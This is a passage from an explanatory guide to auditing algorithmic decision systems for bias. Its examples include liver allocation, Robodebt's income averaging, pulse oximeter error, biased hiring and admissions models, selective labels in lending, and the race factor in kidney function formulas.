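The five-year limit is harder to justify as a measure of life gained. Suppose a transplant would raise a 35-year-old's chance of being alive in five years from 65% to 90%, and a 65-year-old's from 40% to 80%. The benefit is 25 percentage points for the younger patient and 40 for the older, so the older patient gets the liver. If the transplant would add 20 years to the younger patient's life and nine to the older patient's, counting all those years would reverse the order, but the score excludes any after the fifth.

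*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports that after the score was introduced, livers moved from younger to older patients, death rates became equal across ages, and fewer people died in the short term while waiting. In August 2023, agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. That gap does not show how much the five-year limit contributed, because a score based on benefit is also meant to favour people likely to die soon without a transplant.

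A longer horizon does not favour the youngest patients in every dataset either. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients who had transplants with patients who did not. The average gain was 4.9 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those aged 70 and over. A five-year window would therefore miss part of the average gain for patients aged 30 to 69. But the study measured restricted mean survival time, which also excludes survival beyond a cut-off, so it may understate the gain for people in their twenties, who have the most years ahead of them.

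There are reasons to keep the horizon short. Doctors find it difficult to predict how long a person will live with or without a transplant, and a 20-year estimate would depend on data from patients treated two decades ago. Counting every future year would also push older patients down the list, which many people would consider unfair. The designers also had evidence from a simulation, described in *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, in which allocating livers by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life across the population.

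According to agediscrimination.info, NHS Blood and Transplant responded to the complaint about waiting times by saying that the system makes hard choices to save as many lives as possible. This doesn't address that complaint, because using a score can save many lives over five years and still undervalue what happens afterwards.

The organisation later held a formal review and presented draft recommendations to patients in September 2025. According to *NLOS*, a response by the charity PSC Support, the draft linked the long waits of people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease of the bile ducts, to the weight given to age. Doctors typically diagnose PSC in people in their twenties or thirties. The draft recommended that a revised scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also recommended a need-based score that included quality of life, but acknowledged that there were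 few validated ways to measure quality of life.

These recommendations had not yet changed how the scheme ranked patients. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025) describes the benefit score as the basis of the ranking, and its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (November 2025) lists work on the effect of the recommendations as still under way. The charity has reason to worry about delay. It points out that officials had left earlier agreed adjustments unimplemented for more than five years.

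### A yearly figure for a fortnightly question

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong without any machine learning, so training data could not have been the cause. It used a simple automated rule that compared two sets of government records and treated certain differences as debts.

A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figure covered a whole year. The Robodebt scheme spread that figure evenly across the year. As ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains, the scheme then based debts on the difference between this average and the income people had reported while receiving payments.

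An invented example shows how someone who received the right amount could end up with a debt. Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the second half and correctly receives the full benefit.

| Each fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
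|---|---|---|
| Mia's actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she receives | $0 | $600 |
| Earnings according to the average | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due according to the average | No claim | $175 |

Mia earned $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, the benefit would fall by $425 (half of $850) to $175. The rule therefore calculates an overpayment of $425 for each of the last 13 fortnights and produces a bill for $5,525, although she owes nothing.

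Income averaging would give a correct result for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, so a test on people with steady jobs would find no fault. It harms people whose earnings vary. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, a social security expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme, singles out people who do not work standard full-time hours. He also mentions students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A comparison by sex or race might not have revealed the problem, because the people affected were distinguished by their pattern of earnings.

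The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, The New Daily (2023) reported. The Federal Court found income averaging unlawful in 2019. In 2020, the government settled a class action and reduced all debts based wholly or partly on averaging to zero.

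The Royal Commission published its findings in July 2023, describing Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). In a preface, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" (reproduced in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The scheme also broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, as Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2024), notes in its overview of the findings.

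The list of aims would have exposed this error before launch, because the aim was to pay people correctly for each fortnight and the variable covered a year. Checking a hundred cases, including some people with irregular work, against payslips would then have shown how often the variable differed from the payslips.

### When the instrument is wrong for some patients

A variable can mislead if the instrument used to measure it is less accurate for one group, even when it covers the right quantity over the right period. For example, skin pigment can interfere with the light that a pulse oximeter uses to estimate blood oxygen. Researchers check the readings against a blood sample from an artery.

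They look especially for hidden low oxygen, where the device shows an acceptable level but the blood sample shows less than 88%. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites a study in the New England Journal of Medicine. Among patients whose device showed 92% to 96%, 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients had hidden low oxygen. An alarm that sounded only below 92% would miss all of these cases.

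Other hospitals have found smaller gaps in the same direction. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the rates were 9.6% of readings for Black children and 5.8% for White children. *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment* cites research that estimated rates of 6.2% for Black patients, 6.6% for Asian and American Indian patients, and 3.6% for White patients.

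The extent of the resulting harm is less certain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of the research, concludes that hidden low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients. Patients with it fare worse than those without it, but the review found too few comparable studies to reach a firm conclusion about differences in harm between groups.

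A model that uses these readings as a feature can rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient. If developers also use the readings to define the label, for example by training the model to predict a drop below 90%, the usual accuracy test will not reveal the error.

Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' readings would not solve the problem. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of American veterans, found that readings for Black patients were less precise as well as more biased. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes one study of 151,070 patients in which the average error was +0.6 percentage points for Black patients and −0.2 for White patients. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the errors vary, was 9.1 points for Black patients and 6.3 for White patients.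 Subtracting 0.8 points from Black patients' readings would make the average errors equal but would not reduce this greater variation.

An auditor should therefore compare the readings with blood samples separately for each group, near the threshold where the decision changes. This check can still miss errors, because doctors do not take arterial blood from everyone and a patient with a falsely reassuring reading may not be tested. Until a hospital has better devices, it can require a blood test before a borderline reading rules anyone out of treatment.

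### The case for numbers

None of this makes unaided judgement more reliable. The participants in the promotion experiment used no formula, and their choices shifted by 22 percentage points when the researchers changed the format but not the facts. Two managers with the same files may promote different people, and both may be unable to tell an auditor how much weight they gave loyalty.

A formula gives everyone the same weights. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* describes this as part of the appeal of using algorithms to allocate livers, since they may predict outcomes more accurately and consistently. Outsiders can also inspect a written rule. Critics could identify the five-year limit because it is part of the score's definition, whereas there would be no record of a doctor's private habit of discounting the distant future. Inspection works only if the organisation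 allows it and acts on what people find. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) records that in April 2025 patient charities were still asking for the liver calculation to be peer reviewed and shared openly. Whiteford warned about income averaging in 2017, but the government continued with it for two more years.

The best remedy for a missing aim is often to measure it. Presenting both of the engineers' chances as numbers removed the distortion in the promotion experiment. But a hasty number can also do damage, because people may trust it as much as a sound one. If a hospital has no validated measure of quality of life, a made-up score from 1 to 10 would only appear to cover that aim.

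An organisation can instead leave part of the decision to a person who must record their reasons. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped fall outside the national ranking, and doctors at the nearest transplant centre choose who receives them. PSC Support calls this arrangement a lifeline for some patients because it let doctors make up for what the score left out. The charity wants to keep it until a revised scheme has been shown to be fair. The same freedom could favour patients whose doctors argue hardest, so the auditor should compare these decisions by group as well.

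## Examining the training data for past decisions and missing people

Once auditors know what a system predicts and which aims it leaves out, they can examine the records it was trained on. They look for labels that record what staff decided rather than what happened to the person, outcomes that are missing because the organisation turned someone away, and files that contain less information about some groups than others.

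### Labels that record past decisions

In the 1970s, a staff member at St George's Hospital Medical School in London began writing a program to choose which applicants to interview, aiming to save work and make the choices more consistent. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports that the developer studied how the selection panel graded applicants and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's grades. By 1982, the program did all the initial screening.

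The program succeeded in matching the panel's grades, including their bias against women and people from ethnic minorities. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. After two lecturers at the school reported the program, the Commission for Racial Equality investigated and found that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school accepted that the bias was proven and changed its admissions procedures, according to a government answer in Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988).

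*A Blot on the Profession* points out that the percentage of a school's students with non-European names means little without the equivalent percentage for applicants. St George's would have looked good beside other schools, since about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Nobody had collected the figure for applicants, and the commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form.

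From 2014, a team at Amazon built models that gave job applicants one to five stars, using patterns in ten years of résumés, mostly from men. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that the models marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon removed the effect of these terms, but the models also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed". The company had disbanded the team by early 2017. It said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

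Dastin does not report which label the models used. If the label was "hired", the models were copying past decisions, as at St George's. If it was a performance rating, the bias may have come from managers' ratings or from the small number of women in the data. The models also often recommended unqualified people, so the label may have been a poor guide to ability for everyone. The case is therefore stronger evidence about proxy features than about past hiring decisions.

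An auditor should ask who or what produced each label. "Hired", "approved" and "rated excellent" record someone's judgement, while "missed three payments" records an event, although staff still decide which events to log. Errors in human judgement are rarely just random. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by difficult cases, by lasting habits of the person judging, and by passing conditions such as tiredness. Collecting more labels averages out errors from tiredness, but not errors from a habit that everyone judging shares.

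The records alone cannot show how large the label bias is. Suppose a panel approved 30 of 100 applicants from one group. The records would be the same whether 30 deserved approval and the panel judged everyone correctly, or 40 deserved it and the panel wrongly rejected 10 of them. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) corrects for label bias during training, but it takes the size of that bias from knowledge of the field or from a small sample of cases with both biased and unbiased labels.

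An organisation can try to create such a sample by hiding names and other clues to group membership in a few hundred old files and asking independent assessors to grade them again. If one group's grades rise much more than another's, the original label is suspect. The new grades can still be biased, because the files may contain earlier unfair judgements, such as a biased reference from a former manager.

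### Outcomes missing for people who were turned away

A bank can avoid copying its loan officers' decisions by training a model on repayment instead of approval. But the bank only has repayment records for people it lent to, so the applicants it rejected have no labels.

In an invented example, groups A and B each contain 100 loan applicants with identical records. Loan officers interview the applicants and use what they learn, which nobody writes down, to sort them into strong, middling and weak. The groups are equally good risks, but the officers hold group B to a higher standard.

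| Officers' impression | Applicants in each group | Share who would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 95% | Approved | Approved |
| Middling | 40 | 80% | Approved | Rejected |
| Weak | 20 | 50% | Rejected | Rejected |

In each group, 80 of the 100 applicants would repay a loan. The officers approve 80 people in group A, of whom 70 repay, and 40 people in group B, of whom 38 repay. Suppose the bank trains a model that can tell the groups apart but has no record of the interviews. Its predictions depend on the label and on which records the bank uses.

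| Label | Records used for training | Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was approved | All applicants | 80% | 40% |
| Repaid | Approved applicants only | 87.5% | 95% |
| Was approved and repaid | All applicants, with rejected people counted as not repaying | 70% | 38% |

A model trained to predict approval repeats the loan officers' bias, and so does one that treats every rejected applicant as having failed to repay. But a model trained on repayment among approved applicants favours group B, because the officers approved only the safest applicants from that group.

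This is the objection that Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, raise against the slogan "bias in, bias out", which holds that a model trained on biased decisions will be biased in the same way. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model trained on outcomes among selected people becomes more favourable to a group as the past decision-makers become more biased against it. They call this *bias reversal*. The proof splits the model's prediction into two parts:

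predicted repayment = average repayment for everyone with the same records + the advantage of those whom the officers approved

In the example, the first part is 80% for both groups. The second is 7.5 percentage points for group A and 15 for group B. A stricter standard for group B raises only the second part.

### What bias reversal assumes

The model must learn the outcome itself, and only from people whose outcomes the organisation observed. The other two labels in the example break this condition and reproduce the bias.

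A higher bar for group B raises the predictions for its approved applicants only if the officers also used relevant information that the records lack. If the officers had relied only on the records, applicants with the same records would be equally good risks whether or not they were approved. The higher bar would then leave fewer people from group B in the data but would not raise their predictions.

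The proof assumes that the officers apply a higher bar to one group but otherwise rank applicants sensibly, with some random error. If the officers cannot tell strong applicants from weak ones in group B and approve 40 of that group's applicants at random, about 80% will repay, compared with 87.5% in group A, and the model will favour group A. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes, or judgements that are noisier for one group, may lead to different results.

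The outcomes must also be recorded accurately, and the model must be able to tell the groups apart. If it cannot, the higher bar may affect people in both groups, and the gap between them can widen or narrow.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the result is a comparison with what the model would have predicted after fairer decisions. It does not establish that the model is fair. In the example, the model overstates group B's repayment rate by 15 percentage points. A bank that relied on it would lend to people who later default, harming both them and the bank.

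Rambachan and Roth illustrate the result with New York police records of more than 350,000 pedestrian searches from 2008 to 2013. They treated the officer's stated reason for a stop as the unrecorded information, then deleted some search results to simulate different degrees of bias against Black pedestrians. Here, more bias means that police search more Black pedestrians and therefore record more results for them. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained on what the searches found placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. A model trained to predict the decision to search placed more of them there, as did one that counted everyone not searched as carrying nothing illegal. The simulation supports the mathematics, but the researchers created the bias themselves and assumed that the police had recorded search results accurately.

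Real court decisions show why an auditor cannot count on bias reversal. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have missed court or faced a new arrest if released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, estimated these missing outcomes in New York City, where courts assign cases to bail judges almost at random. A judge who released nearly everyone would reveal the misconduct rate for nearly all defendants. No judge was that lenient, so the researchers extrapolated from those with the highest release rates.

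In one study, a conventional model trained only on released defendants gave Black defendants risk scores 8% higher than White defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This was partly because the model treated earlier felony convictions as a sign of risk, and Black defendants were more likely to have one than White defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Adjusting the model's input features and correcting for the missing outcomes of defendants who were not released removed the gap and reduced the average squared prediction error by 12.1%.

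The study shows that a model trained on selected outcomes can still disadvantage a group. It does not disprove Rambachan and Roth's theorem, because it did not show how the model would have scored people if the judges had decided differently. Neither the slogan nor the objection to it is specific enough to replace examining the label, the sample and the features.

### Why tests on accepted people mislead

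Selective labels also distort tests of a system. The *true positive rate* is the share of people with a favourable outcome whom the system picks. In the loan example, 80 people in each group would repay, and the officers approved 70 of them in group A and 38 in group B. The actual true positive rates are therefore 87.5% and 47.5%, a gap of 40 percentage points.

If the bank tests these decisions only on the people it approved, both rates are 100%, because the test leaves out the good applicants the bank rejected. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the gap between the two rates is always zero among accepted people, however unfair the decisions were. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes research in which tests on approved borrowers also misrepresented the accuracy and fairness of credit models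 for the full set of applicants.

Filling the gaps with a model's predictions can create a new error. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the distortion in a group's average outcome equals the group's rejection rate multiplied by the model's average error on its rejected members. In the example, the model predicts a 95% repayment rate for the 60 rejected people in group B, but only 70% of them would repay. That error of 25 points, multiplied by a rejection rate of 60%, inflates the group's overall repayment rate by 15 points. The same calculation for group A gives 7.5 points. The bank would conclude that group B's repayment rate is 7.5 points higher than group A's, when the true rates are equal.

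Starting with a range is more honest. In group B, 38 people repaid and the outcomes of 60 are unknown, so between 38% and 98% of the group would repay. For group A, the range is 70% to 90%. Based on these records, either group could be safer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a single estimate requires stronger assumptions, such as that people with the same records are equally good risks whether or not they were selected. That assumption fails here because the officers based their decisions partly on what they learned in the interviews.

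An auditor should first count the missing outcomes in each group and find out whose decisions caused them to be missing. The auditor should also ask what information those decision-makers had that the model lacks. If a group has many missing outcomes and the decision-makers relied on interviews or other unrecorded information, the auditor should not accept a fairness test that covers only the people the decision-makers selected.

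### Files that contain less about some groups

Sometimes the outcomes are available but the features are less informative about one group. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) examined this problem in American mortgage lending, using anonymised credit reports for 50 million people. For applicants who had been refused a mortgage, they checked whether the applicants later fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards.

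Researchers measured the quality of a widely used credit score by its *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who repaid above a randomly chosen person who defaulted. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If three people repaid and two defaulted, there are six pairs to compare, and a score that orders five of them correctly has an AUC of 5/6, or 0.83. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, a score can have a high AUC and still overstate everyone's risk.

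The AUC was 7% lower for applicants from racial and ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the lowest-income quarter of applicants than for the rest.

Thin credit files were one reason for the gap in AUC. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. People from minorities were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which made later defaults harder to predict. The number and variety of accounts, the length of the file and the history of default together explained about half of the gap.

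Much of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suggest that some groups' first defaults may be harder to predict because their incomes are less stable. Adding records of payday loans did not narrow the gap, so extra data about a neglected group does not always help.

A noisy score can harm people even if it is right on average. In Blattner and Nelson's model of a lender, the lender combines an applicant's score with the average for the applicant's group, and gives the score less weight when it is less reliable:

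estimate = weight × applicant's score + (1 − weight) × group average

Suppose the group average is 60, the lender requires an estimate of 75, and an applicant scores 85. If the score is reliable enough for a weight of 0.8, the estimate is 80 and the applicant gets the loan. If the weight is only 0.5, the estimate is 72.5 and the same applicant is refused. Noise also pulls weak applicants' estimates up towards the average, but this does not get them a loan when the average is below the lender's requirement.

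Blattner and Nelson estimate that making the score equally precise for all groups would reduce the gaps in approval rates by about half. Their simulation held the rest of the mortgage market constant, and they had to infer race from names and addresses, and incomes from a credit bureau's model. Their finding of a gap in predictive power is more reliable, because they measured it directly and got similar results in two ways.

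An auditor can repeat the basic check by calculating the AUC for each group, then comparing the groups again among people with similar amounts of information on file. If the gap in AUC mostly disappears, the organisation needs better information about people with thin files. It can ask applicants for more evidence or send borderline cases for a fuller review. Otherwise the problem may persist, because people who are refused credit have fewer chances to build a record.

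Changing the training method is unlikely to help. Blattner and Nelson built their own models, using up to 219 features from the credit reports. They tried training a separate model for each group, then giving the groups equal weight in a shared model. Neither meaningfully changed the gap.

### Missing people compared with wrong labels

In a test on incomes, Ceccon and colleagues found that wrong labels were more harmful than missing women, although people often assume that a model performs badly for a group because the training data contain too few of its members. This was one of eight such tests they ran on seven datasets. Five are tables of facts about people or places, and two are collections of medical images. They used the income dataset, Adult, twice, once for sex and once for marital status.

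The researchers damaged the training data by either removing members of a disadvantaged group or changing some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They then measured the gap in true positive rates on undamaged data, repeating each test ten times.

The table shows the average gap in percentage points between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. The last column shows how well the other features predict a person's group, measured as an AUC.

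| Dataset and favourable label | Disadvantaged group | No damage | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels changed | Strength of proxy features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income over $50,000 | Women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 0.93 |
| Adult: income over $50,000 | Unmarried people | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 0.99 |
| Compas: no reoffending | African-American defendants | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 0.69 |
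| Crime: low rate of violent crime | Communities classed as non-White | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 0.98 |
| Folktables: employed | People who are not White | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.68 |
| German: good credit risk | People aged 25 or under | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 0.79 |
| NIH: disease on a chest X-ray | Women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k: tumour on a skin image | People with dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 0.89 |

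Removing 80% of a group never changed the gap by a statistically significant amount. Changing 20% of its favourable labels widened the gap significantly in four of the eight tests: both for Adult and both for medical images. (For the images, a "favourable" label is one that would bring a patient medical attention.)

Leaving many members of a group out of the training data may do little harm if the same features predict the outcome in the same way for everyone. If education and working hours predict high income among both men and women, the model can learn the pattern mostly from men. Blattner and Nelson similarly found that models trained separately on each group in their credit data relied on much the same features. Wrong labels do more harm because the model learns a false pattern from them, in which being a woman makes a high income less likely.

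Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two kinds of damage. When 20% of a group's favourable labels were wrong, leaving the group out of training altogether produced a smaller gap in six of the eight tests. They conclude that adding people without checking their labels can do harm. The evidence for this is weaker than for their main finding, because only the result for marital status was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs.

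### Why deleting the protected attribute does not solve the problem

None of these models used the protected attribute as a feature. The income model had no column for sex, but wrong labels for women still widened its gap between women and men.

A separate model could use the other features to distinguish women from men with an AUC of 0.93, so the income model could associate the false pattern with women even without a feature that recorded gender. Amazon's engineers encountered the same problem when they neutralised particular words, because the models could still use other clues.

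Where proxy features are weak, wrong labels in one group tend to harm the other group too. In the Folktables data, changing every favourable label in the disadvantaged group raised the gap only from 5 to 9 points, but the advantaged group's true positive rate also fell. A small gap can therefore mean that wrong labels are hurting both groups, so an auditor should check each group's rate as well as the gap.

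Ceccon and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the features most closely related to the protected attribute, one at a time. As the remaining features revealed less about group membership, wrong labels had less effect on the gap between groups. In the Adult data on marital status, removing just the strongest proxy feature greatly reduced the gaps. In Folktables, where the proxies were weak, removing the strongest one made almost no difference.

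Removing proxies is not always the right repair, because it leaves the wrong labels in place and may discard information needed for accurate predictions. Rambachan and Roth also show that letting a model use race can reduce discrimination. An organisation that deletes the protected attribute from the model's features should keep a secure copy for the audit, because it cannot calculate any of the gaps in the table without one.

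### The Data Bias Profile

Most organisations have no undamaged data to test on. Ceccon and colleagues therefore propose a *Data Bias Profile* to find signs of missing people, label bias and proxies in the data an organisation already has. The auditor randomly splits the dataset into a training part and a test part, then calculates three measures. In the formulas, A is the advantaged group and B is the disadvantaged group.

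1. **Representation difference.** Subtract group B's share of the records from group A's.

   representation difference = share of A − share of B

Men make up 68% of the Adult dataset and women 32%, so the difference is 0.36. The auditor should compare this difference with the one in the population the system will serve.

2. **Separation difference.** Train a model to predict the label, then check how well its scores separate people with favourable labels from people with unfavourable ones. Calculate the AUC within each group, then across the groups:

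   within-group difference = AUC within A − AUC within B

   cross-group difference = AUC(favourable A, unfavourable B) − AUC(favourable B, unfavourable A)

   separation difference = (within-group difference + cross-group difference) ÷ 2

The first AUC in the cross-group formula is the chance that a person in A with a favourable label scores higher than a person in B with an unfavourable one, and the second is the same chance with the groups swapped.

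3. **Proxy strength.** Train another model to predict which group each person belongs to, using all the features except the protected attribute. Its AUC on the test part is the proxy strength. A value near 0.5 means the features reveal little, and a value near 1 means they almost identify the group.

For the separation difference, suppose the AUC is 0.86 within group A and 0.80 within group B, a difference of 0.06. Across groups, the model ranks a favourable case from A above an unfavourable case from B 92% of the time, but a favourable case from B above an unfavourable case from A only 72% of the time, a difference of 0.20. The separation difference is the average of the two, (0.06 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.13. A positive value means the model is worse at identifying deserving members of group B, which is what label bias against them would produce.

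When Ceccon and colleagues deliberately damaged their datasets, each measure generally responded to the kind of damage it was designed to detect and changed fairly little under the other kinds. The exception was the Compas dataset, where the separation difference barely rose as they changed more labels.

The separation difference is only indirect evidence of label bias. Thin files can lower the AUC within group B even if every label is correct. The cross-group difference can also rise if favourable outcomes really are more common in group A, because its members then score higher on average. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data that reflect real differences between groups. A high value is a reason to regrade some old files, but the labels may still be biased when the value is low.

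The profile also has no thresholds for deciding when a value is too high, and it compares only two groups at a time. It has no measure for selective labels, so a bank that ran it on approved borrowers would learn nothing about the people it had refused. The experiments behind it used standard research datasets and artificial errors placed at random among a group's favourable labels. Real errors may be concentrated among particular people, such as women returning from maternity leave, and could have different effects.

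### When adding people helps

Representation did matter in some of the same experiments. When Ceccon and colleagues removed all the women from the Adult data, the gap widened as much as it did when they changed the labels of a fifth of the high-earning women. Removing all the women from the chest X-ray data also widened the gap significantly. A model may be able to learn from a few members of a group, but having none is riskier.

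Leaving a group out of the training data may do more harm when a model works with images, because the group's appearance may differ in ways the model cannot learn from anyone else. In the best-known study, published in 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru reported that commercial programs misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. This was strong evidence of unequal performance, but a test of finished products cannot isolate the training data as the cause. Leaving people out also does not always have a measurable effect on image models. In the skin-image test, removing everyone with dark skin from the training data made no statistically significant difference to the gap.

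The law and technical standards still treat representation as central. Ceccon and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act and guidance from the American standards agency NIST as examples. They claim that changing a group's share of the training data often does little for fairness, while errors in that group's labels can do a great deal of damage. They explicitly warn against using their results as a reason to neglect inclusion.

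When an organisation has few carefully labelled records from a small group, Ceccon and colleagues recommend using them first for testing. If a test includes only 10 women who deserve a favourable decision, one changed prediction moves their true positive rate by 10 percentage points. With 200 such women, it moves the rate by half a point, so the auditor can tell a real gap from chance much more easily.

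## Examining the categories into which people and outcomes are sorted

Every record in a decision system uses categories that someone defined to sort people and events. Input categories determine how the system describes a person, label categories determine which outcomes count as the same, and audit categories determine which groups the auditor compares. Merging or splitting any of these categories can create a gap between groups or hide one.

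### Race in the formula for kidney function

Doctors assess kidney function by how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring this directly is slow, so laboratories calculate an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a breakdown product of muscle. A higher creatinine level gives a lower estimate.

For years, the standard formulas also sorted patients into Black and non-Black. One widely used formula multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159, and another by 1.210 (HCPLive, 2026). UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing 'race adjustment' may improve kidney transplant odds* attributes the adjustment to earlier studies suggesting that Black people may have naturally higher creatinine levels.

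Suppose a White patient and a Black patient have the same age, sex and creatinine level, and the formula gives both an eGFR of 18 before adjusting for race. The adjustment raises the Black patient's eGFR to 18 × 1.159 = 20.9. In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to 20, so only the White patient's time begins. The adjustment delayed the start of waiting time for any Black patient whose unadjusted eGFR was between about 17.3 and 20. A patient with one Black and one White parent could get either result, depending on which race a clerk recorded.

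The higher estimates also delayed referrals to specialists. As a result, patients who reached kidney failure often joined the transplant list later, according to HCPLive.

The argument for keeping the race factor was accuracy. Chu and colleagues, quoted by Healio (2021), wrote that it was meant to make the estimates more precise and less statistically biased. Inker and colleagues tested this in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021) by comparing estimates with direct measurements. The table shows the median errors, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

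| Formula | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| With the race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Same formula, factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New formula, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The race factor in the kidney function formula made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, but deleting it caused a larger error in the other direction. Fitting a new formula to all patients together spread the error across Black and non-Black patients. The same category can help in one decision and harm in another. Underestimating kidney function gets a patient onto the transplant list sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to withhold a drug or reduce the dose, or stop someone from donating a kidney.

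Inker and colleagues found a better option than keeping or merging the categories, which was to leave race out of the formulas and add cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle. These formulas were more accurate and left smaller differences between Black and other participants. When a category stands in for something biological, an auditor should ask whether the organisation could measure that instead.

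In 2021, the American Society of Nephrology and the National Kidney Foundation recommended removing race from the calculation, arguing that race is a social construct, not a biological one. The national transplant network banned formulas that include race in June 2022, according to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations*. From January 2023, it also let hospitals correct past delays. According to SRTR, the national registry of transplant patients, a hospital had to document that a Black patient's eGFR was above 20 with the race factor but would have been 20 or lower without it. The network then backdated the patient's waiting time to the date of that test.

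CU Anschutz reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the year after the change. The American Kidney Fund puts the total at more than 21,000 people, who gained an average of just over a year and a half of waiting time. Among Black patients, the policy was associated with about five more transplants per 1,000 listings. BlackDoctor's *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates* describes the comparison behind that figure, which used transplant rates before and after the change among 181,314 candidates of all races. Other changes over the same period could have affected the transplant rate, but the corrections to waiting times are documented.

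### A fraud label that included honest mistakes

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment. Since May 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to score these requests. Requests with high scores go to a member of staff, who approves or declines them.

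According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026), DWP's label counted a claim as positive if it contained an inaccuracy, whether the claimant had lied or made a mistake. DWP itself has described what the model predicts in different ways. In a reply to a freedom of information request, collected in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025), it described the model as finding an increased risk of "incorrectness or fraud". In a public record of the tool from December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, it described the output as the probability that an advance is fraudulent. According to that record, the label is based on the outcomes of past advances, but DWP withheld the details of the training data.

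An invented example shows why it matters to distinguish fraud from mistakes. Groups A and B each make 1,000 requests and commit fraud equally often, but people in group B make more mistakes, perhaps because their circumstances are more complicated.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate fraud | 20 | 20 |
| Honest error | 20 | 60 |
| Positive if the label is "incorrect" | 4% | 8% |
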